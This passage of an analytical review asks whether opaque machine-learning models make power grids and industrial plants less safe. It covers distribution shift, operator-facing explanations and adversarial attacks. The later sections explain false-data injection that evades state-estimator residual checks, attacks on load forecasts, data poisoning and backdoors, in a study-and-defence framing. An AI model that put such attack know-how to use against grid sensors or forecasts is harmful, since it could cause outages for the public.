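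If nobody has checked, the operators will still notice the error on the day, because when the temperature passes −10 °C, demand will be 62 GW and the forecast will still be 60 GW. But they won't know why. A faulty meter or an unexpected factory start-up could also produce a gap of 2 GW, but neither would make it grow to 7 GW by evening. The operators may have time to start more power stations if they work out at breakfast that the model has reached its limit, but probably not if they work it out at five in the afternoon. In this case, a readable model could prevent a blackout even though it makes the same wrong forecast.

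### Demand under lockdown

The cold day is one kind of distribution shift, in which an input falls outside the range of the training data. In another kind, the inputs look normal but their relationship with the output changes. Engineers often call this drift when it happens slowly, for example as households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps. It can also happen within days, as it did in the spring of 2020, when governments closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19 and electricity demand on a mild Tuesday was no longer the same as on similar days before.

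Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured the effect on several models. They worked at EDF, France's main electricity provider, whose lead forecasting tool was a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up separate curves for inputs such as temperature and time of year, and it is fairly readable because an engineer can plot each curve. They tested a version that also used demand from the previous day and the previous week, and trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019.

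They compared it with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts demand from its recent values, and with versions of the additive model that kept adjusting to new data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
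| Additive model with slow updating | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| The same, allowed a sudden change on 16 March | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Weighted mix of twelve forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The lockdown more than tripled the additive model's error even though the model was readable, and experts had to correct the forecasts. The lockdown was public knowledge, so nobody needed to inspect the model to find the cause.

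The third and fourth rows of the table show two versions of the model that multiply each curve by a factor and update the factors as new data arrive. One is built on the assumption that the factors hardly ever change, and it did almost no better than the original model in the first month. The other differs only in that the researchers let the factors move freely on the day the lockdown began. Its error was far smaller, but the improvement depended on a person recognizing that conditions had changed and adjusting the model.

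The model's simplicity probably helped with the repair. Obst and colleagues had only about ten factors to adjust, so a few days of data were enough to make a difference. They could also interpret the adjustments. When they retrained the model's coefficients on lockdown data, the influence of the previous day's demand fell for working days, especially Mondays, and rose for Saturdays. The original model had learned that demand jumps after a Sunday and drops after a Friday, whereas under lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. The model's readability helped them diagnose the change, although a plot of demand would also have shown the resemblance to Saturdays.

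Deep networks faced the same problem. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023), a study of Portugal, notes that the lockdown brought a sharp and unprecedented drop in demand, and that any conventional model trained on earlier data can be expected to do worse in 2020.

Grid operators' own forecasts also became less accurate, but not everywhere. According to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), California's grid operator overestimated demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% in April 2020, while Germany's error shrank from a 3.51% underestimate to a 2.49% overestimate. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) found that errors in most US electricity markets shrank after May 2020 and stayed within a tolerable range throughout.

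The lockdown was also a relatively mild test, because the forecasts were mostly too high. Having too many power stations ready wastes money, but operators can usually turn some of them down. A cold spell instead pushes demand above the forecast. The operational argument also depends on engineers repairing readable models faster than opaque ones, and none of these studies measured whether they did.

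### Weather that nobody has recorded

Load forecasts depend on weather forecasts, so a fault in a weather model can affect the grid. If the weather model in the cold-day example had predicted −12 °C instead of −15 °C, the demand forecast would have been 3 GW too low even with a perfect demand equation. Weather centres have begun to use deep networks in their daily work, partly because they need far less computing power than physics-based models. The question is how well these networks predict conditions more extreme than any in their training data.

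Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024). A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. The team trained one version of the FourCastNet network on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015. For another version, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the three strongest categories on the usual scale. For others, they removed such storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested the networks on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

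All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast a Category 5 storm. Results were more promising when the training data included strong storms from a different ocean. A forecaster comparing average scores would have missed this dangerous gap, but could have suspected it from the list of storms in the training data, without understanding the network. Similarly, an operator who knows that a load model's coldest training day was −8 °C has good reason to distrust its forecasts at −15 °C.

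*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison covers every case in 2020 in which the weather at some place on land was hotter, colder or windier than in the same month of any year from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid cell and time separately.

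Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES on average, but HRES forecast record-breaking weather better at almost every forecasting range. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if they have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The random forest behaves similarly on the cold day, although it has a strict mathematical limit that neural networks lack.

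Later studies make the comparison much less one-sided. Part of the trouble is that scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred favors a model that predicts records all the time, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted false alarms as well. (Zhongwei Zhang is an author of both papers.) HRES missed 47% of heat records in 2022, while the AI models GraphCast and Aurora missed 70% and 73%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast never happened, compared with 50% for GraphCast and 29% for Aurora. Which model is better depends on whether a missed record does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does for a grid operator in a cold spell.

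The AI models in these two studies also produce a single forecast, and they are trained to predict something like the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme ones. Newer AI models instead produce an ensemble, a set of dozens of possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these newer models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2.

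The gap was smaller when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63% of records and the AI models 50–52%. They studied only temperature in a single year, and they don't rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating. But even if they do, these AI ensembles were no worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat.

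Results for cyclones are mixed but improving. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Developers of another model, WeatherNext Cyclones, added a database of historical cyclones to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, on average, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. If the extra data caused the improvement, developers can repair a weakness in an opaque model without first finding out how the network produces it.

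Opacity may still have slowed the diagnosis. The weather model GraphCast came out in 2023, and in October 2026 researchers were still arguing about whether models of its kind can forecast extreme weather. Anyone can check a small decision tree for a cap on its predictions, while researchers have to infer whether a neural network has one from hundreds of thousands of forecasts, and the answer depends on how they score them. But much of the argument was about which scoring method is fair, and that question would remain even if the networks were easy to read.

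### A forecast of clean air during a wildfire

Rudin uses a case from outside the power grid to argue against proprietary black boxes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed estimates from the company BreezoMeter that showed the air quality as good and ideal for outdoor activities, while other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a free, well-tested air-quality index that would have given a reliable answer.

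This failure concerned public health, but it didn't stay hidden for long, because people could see the ash and compare the estimate with others. Outsiders couldn't work out the cause, at least partly because BreezoMeter's method was proprietary. The case shows that the public can't check a secret model. BreezoMeter's engineers may have found the fault quickly or been as puzzled as everyone else, so the case doesn't show that the model was too complex for its makers to repair.

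### Whether an opaque model has caused a blackout

There appears to be no public report of a power cut that investigators traced to an opaque machine learning model. The documented harm to grids is milder and consists of bad forecasts, extra costs and corrections that experts had to make by hand.

This clean record is only weak evidence against the more alarming versions of the argument. Most models on the grid only advise, and reserves cover most of their mistakes. Some of the important models, like EDF's, are readable. Utilities also have little reason to publish near misses, and an investigator might write "forecast error" in a report without asking what kind of model made the forecast. As operators hand more decisions to software, a clean record from the advisory period will be a less reliable guide to future failures.

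The best-known example of a hidden software failure on a grid occurred in August 2003, when the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working and the operators didn't realise it for more than an hour. They missed the early signs of a disturbance that went on to cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation also blamed other failures, including trees that had grown too close to power lines. This is the kind of delay that the operational argument is concerned with, but the alarm system was conventional software with rules written by programmers, not machine learning, and the operators needed a warning that it had stopped.

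### Whether the shift is to blame

One could object that distribution shift causes all of these failures and that opacity has little to do with them. There is good evidence for the first claim. EDF's additive model was readable and still failed under lockdown. The small tree's error on the cold day is exactly as large as the forest's. The FourCastNet experiment gives even clearer evidence, because all the versions were equally opaque and differed only in which storms were in their training data. Beisbart notes that physics-based weather models are opaque too, so HRES's advantage on the 2020 records probably came from the laws of physics in it.

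Someone who makes the operational argument can accept all this, because the argument holds as long as opacity makes failures last longer. This reply is more convincing for some stages of a failure than for others.

Readable models have a clear advantage before a failure, when someone can spot and fix a flat limit or a missing input. They have hardly any advantage in noticing a load forecast error as it happens, because meters measure demand continuously. They help with diagnosis when the cause is uncertain, as with the unexplained 2 GW on the cold morning, but not when everyone knows the cause, as in a lockdown.

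People can often correct a model's errors without knowing their cause. Wessel and colleagues also tested a simple statistical adjustment that corrects typical errors in the physics-based ensemble's output without changing the simulation. It cut the share of heat records that the ensemble missed entirely from 39–45% to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. An engineer could apply a similar correction to the output of an opaque load model. However, a correction based on past errors can fail when conditions change again, and it is hard to predict when that will happen without knowing why the model was wrong.

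The objection is right about what causes the failures, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. How much opacity matters seems to depend largely on how soon people would find out about a mistake anyway. Operators can compare a load forecast with actual demand within a day or so, so they will notice if an opaque model starts to drift. An interconnection study may be wrong for years before an unusual day tests it. An intrusion detector at a solar plant may run even longer before its first real attack, and if it misses that attack, operators will see no alarm, just as they would on a day without one.

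## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

Showing operators the reasons for an opaque model's outputs could help them notice when it is wrong. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee make this case for nuclear power plants. Operators there make the final decision, so Shin and Lee want them to have enough information to judge independently even when the model's diagnosis is wrong. Subhash Lakshminarayana, an engineer at the University of Warwick, told *Communications of the ACM* that explainable AI "can be a key tool" for decisions in grid control rooms.

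Some advocates want explanations to increase operators' trust, which is slightly different from helping them catch errors. Butt and Schäfer (2024), for example, write in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* that software's actions to stabilise a grid have to convince operators. A convincing explanation is useful when the software is right but harmful when it is wrong, because operators then need an explanation that makes them suspicious.

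An explanation must meet three conditions to help an operator catch an error. It must be faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the model did. The operator must be able to understand it in the time available, which may be a few minutes. And it must lead to a better decision than the operator would have made from the model's output alone.

### Whether the explanation matches the model

Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. This matters in a control room because the operator doesn't know where. An explanation that fits ordinary days may well fail on unusual ones, when operators most need it. Rudin adds that engineers who suspect a fault have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

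Explanations of a single output can avoid this problem, but they can still leave out important information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture affected the output, but not how.

Two exact attributions can also disagree, even when the equation is perfectly readable. To calculate Shapley values, analysts have to decide what stands in for a missing input. With the equation that adds 0.6 GW of demand for each degree below 15 °C, the cold on a 5 °C day accounts for 6 GW if 15 °C stands in for a missing temperature. It accounts for only 1.2 GW if the stand-in is the winter average of, say, 7 °C. The first figure compares that day with a mild day, and the second compares it with a normal winter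 day. Both are correct, but an operator looking at a bar chart may not know which comparison it shows.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley attribution that differ in how they replace missing inputs. No version was best on every measure. The version that replaces missing inputs with zero did best on a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers remove the inputs ranked most important and measure how quickly the model becomes uncertain. But its rankings differed from those of versions that use real data as replacements.

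Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes how to fine-tune a network so that its explanations change drastically while its accuracy hardly changes. In the paper's example, a lazy developer finds bias in a model that predicts income and hides it instead of fixing it. A regulator who has only the altered model can't detect this. Utilities that buy a model and its explanations from the same vendor could have a similar problem.

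### Finding the sensor that an attacker changed

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested explanations on industrial control systems, the operational technology that runs plants. Attackers can harm a plant by falsifying sensor readings or the commands to actuators, such as valves and pumps. A typical detector uses recent data to predict every reading, then raises an alarm if the average of the squared errors exceeds a threshold. Operators then know that something is abnormal, but not which component to check.

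Fung and colleagues used recorded attacks on two water systems in Singapore, SWaT for treatment and WADI for distribution, and created 89 anomalies in a simulated chemical plant. This gave them 156 manipulations with known locations. They built two statistical detectors and three neural network detectors, and tried eight attribution methods, including SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA, which was designed for security.

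The simplest way to locate an attack is to rank the components by prediction error. An earlier study reported that this found eight out of ten attacks within the top few components. In the larger test, the manipulated component ranked first in only 8% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector, and fell outside the top ten in at least a quarter of them. The attribution methods did no better when the alarm was raised. With the neural networks, ranking by error placed the manipulated component in the top 14–19% on average, while the three best attribution methods placed it in the top 19–26%.

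Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason for this, because the alarm depends on the average of the errors, so ranking components by error shows exactly how much each contributed. The worst result, 8%, came from the simplest detector, a linear equation that predicts each reading from its past values. The larger problem is that the component that contributes most to an alarm may not be the one the attacker changed. Suppose an attacker makes a tank's level sensor read too low. The controller opens a valve, pressure changes downstream, and a pump speeds up. The pump may soon be further from its normal behaviour than the sensor, and a perfectly faithful explanation will then point to the pump.

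Timing therefore matters a great deal. In one attack on SWaT, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down part of the plant, and a network raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted. Very early alarms are also a problem, because most of the data the method examines are still normal. Fung and colleagues recalculated the attributions with data that began exactly when each attack did. With one network, LEMNA's average placing improved from the top 25% to the top 11%. Operators can't do this during an attack because they don't know when it began.

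All the methods were worse at locating attacks when the attacker changed a value only slightly, and the attribution methods had particular trouble with on/off equipment. Fung and colleagues got better results by combining the error ranking with saliency maps and LEMNA, especially when they waited 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

Seven practitioners also rated hypothetical lists of suspect components from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of five that omitted the faulty component 10% of the time scored 4.1. A list of twenty with the same error rate, which is roughly what the combined method could provide, scored 3.1. A list of all 34 components, which can't omit the faulty one, scored 2.4. So practitioners would accept imperfect help if it narrowed the search, although their ratings don't show whether they would find the fault faster.

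Later methods mostly try to improve on this by using more knowledge of the plant. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises SHAP and LEMNA for scoring components one at a time and instead scores interactions between sensors and actuators. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) uses a map of which variables depend on one another, and applies it to an attack on a water treatment plant. The map doesn't show the direction of these dependencies, so someone who knows the control logic still has to work out what caused what. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, builds the plant's physical connections into the detector. The model is smaller than leading alternatives and detects attacks about as well.

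*SRLR* (2025) recovers the plant's control rules as readable formulas instead of explaining a black box. It raises an alarm when the plant breaks one of these rules. In one attack, an intruder switched an actuator off when the recovered rule required it to be on. An operator can check a reason like that against the plant's documents. The method is less useful when an attacker changes the reading of a sensor that has no fixed relationship with any actuator, unless the false value falls outside the valid range.

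### Sensible reasons for a wrong forecast

An operator can also receive a faithful explanation, understand it and still miss the error. The random forest described earlier, whose coldest training day was −8 °C, forecasts 60 GW at −15 °C, when true demand is 67 GW. Every tree handles −15 °C the same way as −8 °C, so Shapley attribution gives the same shares for both. If the forecast without any information is 45 GW, the operator might see that the cold adds 14 GW and the weekday adds 1 GW.

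This explanation describes the model correctly, takes seconds to read and fits what the operator knows about cold weather. Nothing in it suggests that 7 GW is missing. The operator could notice the problem by comparing today's explanation with the one for the −8 °C day, since the cold's share should have grown but hasn't. But a screen that shows only today's forecast gives the operator no reason to make that comparison.

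Perhaps operators would do better if they could see the entire model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear equation. Some could see its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The equation had two inputs for some participants and eight for others, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same prediction.

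As expected, people who saw the two-input equation were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, although following the model would usually have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The equation added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

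Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Their other two experiments support this. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those with the clear model corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. In the last experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants made better estimates, and whether they saw the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

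A utility could warn operators that today is colder than any day in the training data without examining how its model works. It would only need to compare today's temperature with those in the training data.

These participants were not experts, and they used one simple model for a short time. Grid operators who work with the same equation every day might learn to spot its weaknesses. But the participants saw the model itself rather than a post-hoc explanation, so an unfaithful explanation can't account for the result.

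### Studies of professionals and plant control

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied people more like the intended users. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with and without Shapley explanations and decided whether each was risky. In 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions of the explanations improved accuracy, but explanations consistently made people more confident. The standard technical scores for explanations did not predict which ones people would find clear or helpful.

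The researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Greater confidence doesn't prove that this happened, because people can feel surer of a decision that they would have made anyway. To measure it, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the machine. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), about operators who watch for attacks on drones, records their decisions before and after they see the AI's advice. This gives two rates:

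- how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice
- how often people who were right resist incorrect advice

A merely persuasive explanation makes operators more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. A useful one improves at least one of these rates without lowering the other. Average accuracy can hide the difference, because the errors operators avoid by trusting good advice may cancel out those they make by trusting bad advice.

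Some studies have found benefits. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 people in a simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected deviations and recommended procedures, with specific values for the current situation. The system combined a deep network with a readable diagram of causes and decisions that experts had built from the plant's physics. It improved performance and reduced workload.

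The system's effect on people's awareness of the plant is less clear. Abbas and colleagues report that awareness increased in the scenarios they tested, but warn that it could fall and that people might rely on the system too much. They compared people with and without this support, so the benefit may have come from good recommendations rather than from the reasons given for them.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studies explanations in a task where software helps people search for the best settings. When people received explanations as rules or pictures, their average rating of the task's mental demand fell from about 65 to 60 on a 100-point scale. Making a task feel easier would be welcome in a busy control room, but it isn't evidence that people catch more mistakes.

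*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. The tool offers several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Its designers hope this will limit both blind trust and blanket distrust. The idea seems sensible, since people who compare options have to do some thinking of their own. A test would include some bad options and count how often operators choose them.

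None of these studies shows that grid or plant operators catch more of a model's errors because they see its reasons.

### What an interpretable model would also cause

Operators can rely too much on transparent models too. An operator who has seen a thousand good forecasts has little reason to check the next one, whether it comes from a neural network or an equation. In the first apartment experiment, everyone who had a model overpriced the odd apartments compared with people who had none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have already seen. The clear models made the overpricing worse for the apartment with three bathrooms.

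Alarm load depends mainly on how often a detector gives false alarms. Fung and colleagues set the threshold for their neural networks so that about one normal reading in 2,000 would exceed it. At one reading per second, this is about 43 readings a day. Even if these came in bunches, operators could get several false alarms a day while years passed between real attacks. Practitioners in the survey complained of "wild goose chases". An explanation reduces this burden if it helps someone dismiss a false alarm sooner, but adds to it if it gives them twenty more components to check. A readable detector with the same error rate would produce just as many false alarms, though engineers might find it easier to work out the cause and fix it.

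Loss of skill is harder to assess because none of these experiments measured it. If software forecasts demand every day, operators get less practice at forecasting it themselves, a skill they will need when the software fails. This would happen with a readable forecast too. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want designers to counteract it with tools that help operators learn, for example by letting them explore a problem or requiring them to contribute to the answer.

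Readable models may have an advantage because people can learn them. In a pilot for one of the apartment experiments, people who had seen the two-input equation began to make estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, apparently because they had learned the equation. A grid operator who has learned that each degree below 15 °C adds 0.6 GW of demand could make a rough forecast by hand if the software stopped. But people can also learn a model's mistakes, including the extra $350,000 that the apartment equation adds for a third bathroom.

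### Explanations for engineers

The case for explanations is stronger when engineers use them to review a model offline. The engineers have hours rather than minutes, know what happened, and can change an input and rerun the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd apartments in their study by noticing from the coefficients that the equation overpriced extra bathrooms. The coefficients helped them predict where the equation would make a mistake, although seeing the coefficients made participants worse at correcting it. The researchers say that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box.

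Rudin had a similar experience on a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where the data included cable records going back to the 1890s. Because the team could interpret its models, it found problems in the data and false assumptions about how people had produced that data.

Post-hoc explanations can help engineers too. Fung and colleagues recommend using attributions after an incident, when engineers can try different starting times on stored plant data. In their tests, the attribution methods located attacks the detector had missed about as well as those it had caught, so engineers could also use these methods to investigate damage that never set off an alarm.

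After the random forest failed on the cold day, an engineer could plot how much the cold contributed to each forecast against temperature. The contribution would stop growing at −8 °C, which would point to the cause of the error.

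## How opacity bears on deliberate attacks

Unlike a cold spell, an intruder can choose how a model goes wrong and search for weak points that operators have missed. People who call opaque models a security risk may mean any of three things:

- Opaque models are easier to fool with false inputs.
- Tampering with an opaque model is harder to detect.
- Keeping a model's details secret endangers the system. (Others hold that secrecy protects it.)

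A model can be easy to fool even if nobody could tamper with it unnoticed, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Fooling a model that anyone can read

An adversarial input is input data that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. It is tempting to blame the complexity of neural networks, but a linear model has the same weakness. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

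output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker can move each input by at most ε. The worst case is that every input moves in the direction that helps the attacker, so that all the small effects add up. The output then changes by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 200 inputs, weights of size 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the change is 0.01 × 200 × 0.5 = 1. If the model raises an alarm when its output passes 0.5, an attack that would have scored 1.2 now scores 0.2, and the operators get no alarm.

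Random errors of the same size do much less harm because most of them cancel out. If each of the 200 inputs were off by 0.01 in a random direction, the output would typically change by only about 0.07. A model can therefore work well with noisy sensors for years and still be easy for an attacker to fool.

This calculation depends on the number of inputs and the size of the weights, not on whether people can read the model. Small changes to the inputs are unlikely to distort the three-term demand equation's forecast much because it has so few of them. A false reading of one degree moves the forecast by 0.6 GW, and the attacker has no other sensor to falsify.

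In a nonlinear model, the effect of changing an input also depends on its starting value. A small decision tree might forecast 56 GW just above −7 °C and 60 GW just below it. Near −7 °C, a temperature reading that is wrong by 0.2 °C could then change the forecast by 4 GW, while the same error at −12 °C would not change it. A neural network can also be very sensitive to small changes in some input ranges and barely respond in others, and an attacker can search for the sensitive ranges.

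Defenders can work out the worst case for a linear model by adding up its weights, and for a small tree by comparing neighbouring branches. For a large network, they must either search for the worst case, and may miss it, or use formal verification. Opacity therefore makes it harder to know how easily someone could fool a model. Experiments are needed to show whether it also makes the model easier to fool.

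### False readings that agree with one another

Grid operators already rely on a readable model that has this kind of weakness. Meter readings on a grid are never perfectly consistent, so a program called a state estimator finds the set of voltages that best fits them all. It then calculates the residual, the gap between the actual readings and the readings those voltages would produce. A large residual suggests that at least one meter is wrong.

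In the simplest version, the readings z depend on the state of the grid x through a table of known numbers H, which describes how the grid is connected:

z = Hx + noise

Suppose the estimator settles on the state x̂. If an attacker shifts the readings by Hc, where c is a false change in the state, the estimator settles on x̂ + c instead. The residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. The false readings agree with one another, and the program checks only for disagreement. Engineers can read every line of this model, but the attack works anyway. It does require the attacker to know how the grid is connected and to control enough of the meters.

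Hoque, Sharif and colleagues reproduced the attack on a simulated grid with 14 junctions in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026). The attack changed the residual by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is effectively zero. An attack designed for a linear estimator won't generally work against the nonlinear estimators that operators use, but an attacker who knows the nonlinear equations exactly can design one that does.

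The team then trained a random forest of 300 trees to recognise such attacks. They call it interpretable because they can apply SHAP to it, but a forest of that size is still a black box. Their simulated attacker could repeatedly check the suspicion score the forest gave each set of false readings, which lowered the forest's F1 score from 0.97 to 0.33. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In another test, on a grid with some unmetered lines, the forest caught only 26% of the false readings. Adversarial training, or retraining a model on examples of attacks, raised this to 53% but lowered the F1 score on ordinary data from 0.89 to 0.84.

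So an informed attacker could fool both the readable estimator and the opaque forest. Hoque and colleagues argue that a detector's ability to catch attacks depends on the data it receives rather than on the type of model. In their tests on recorded messages from grid control equipment, a detector given only the message headers caught 87–98% of the attacks that disturbed the pattern of messages, but only 11–35% of those that changed the values inside them. A readable detector would have the same trouble, because the headers don't contain the values.

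Their most promising defence is a simple statistical test that looks for departures from the grid's normal range of states, which is fairly narrow because loads normally vary in familiar ways. In a simulated grid with 118 junctions, the attacker introduced the false shift gradually. The test caught every attack that grew by at least 0.05 degrees of voltage angle per time step, and 48% of those that grew by 0.02 degrees. A test for sudden changes caught only 14% of these slowest attacks. An attacker who coordinates false readings at many junctions, so that the grid appears to stay in its normal range, may still get past both tests.

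### Attacks on energy forecasts

An attacker can also mislead operators about future electricity demand. In an early study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three neural networks to forecast Swiss demand. They assumed that an attacker could falsify the temperatures from an online weather service by up to 4 °F (about 2.2 °C) and knew the general type of network but not its weights. In one version, the attacker used a copy of the training data to build a substitute network to practise on. In the other, the attacker did not have this data but could query the real network.

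Without an attack, the networks' average errors were between 1.5% and 1.7%. They rose to 9–13% when the attacker had the training data and 12–13% when the attacker could make queries. The researchers then used the false forecasts to schedule seven power stations in a simulated grid with a 3% reserve. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down, the grid cut off some customers on 27% of days using the training data and on 31% using queries. The researchers did not test any defences.

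These results show that an attacker could cause a power cut through a forecast, but not that opacity made this possible. All three forecasters were neural networks, so the study has no readable model for comparison. Part of the effect would also occur with any good forecaster, because demand depends on the weather. The three-term equation's forecast would change by about 1.3 GW if someone falsified the temperature by 2.2 °C on a cold day. Chen, Tan and Zhang expect their attacks to work on any model that is sensitive to its inputs.

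A large forecast error doesn't always do much damage. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studies factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. The attacker has full knowledge of a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices. One attack made the forecast as wrong as possible, and another tried to reverse the day's price pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first caused two to three times as much forecast error but cost the factories less. An error that raises the forecast price by the same amount in every hour doesn't change which hour is cheapest.

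Kortmann and Cramer judged that people would probably notice changes to the inputs larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. With changes below that limit, the factories kept about 90% of their savings, so a factory that would have saved 8.3% of its electricity costs still saved roughly 7.5%. With changes five times that limit, the most flexible factories lost all their savings. The study did not include a defence or test what people would notice.

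In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a defence for newer forecasters that resemble large language models. They assume an attacker who controls some electricity meters, can query the forecaster and knows how the defence works, but not its exact settings. The defence looks for suspicious stretches of data and smooths them, using the same customer's past records as a guide. The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 in all six combinations of dataset and attack. The anomaly detector that comes with one commercial forecaster never scored above 0.32.

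Repairing the data was harder. On one dataset, an attack raised the forecasts' squared error to 10.4 times their normal variation. The repair cut this by 89%, to 1.1 times, but a forecast that distorted is still close to useless. The repair also did worst on rare events. The program found a close enough match in the customer's history to attempt a repair in only 55% of these cases, and about 10% of its repairs made the forecast worse. An attacker could therefore do the most damage on the unusual days when operators most need the forecast.

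This defence doesn't change the forecaster's weights, so engineers could presumably add it to a readable model as well. As in the earlier studies, nobody gave a readable and an opaque forecaster the same false inputs and compared the results. These experiments therefore don't establish that opaque forecasters are easier to fool, though the claim is plausible for networks that have many inputs and whose output can change sharply when those inputs change slightly.

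### Tampering with a model before anyone uses it

An attacker who tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, which is called data poisoning, may not need to falsify many inputs later. Suppose an attacker alters a utility's old records so that cold days appear to need less electricity. When engineers refit the demand equation, the predicted increase in demand per degree of cooling might drop from 0.6 GW to 0.4 GW. They could notice this by comparing the new equation with last year's. In a neural network, no single weight would reveal the change, but engineers could still find it by comparing the old and new networks' forecasts at −5 °C.

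A backdoor is hidden behaviour designed to escape testing. It appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal it. An attacker could hide a backdoor among the millions of weights in a network, but not in a three-term equation, where any extra term would be visible.

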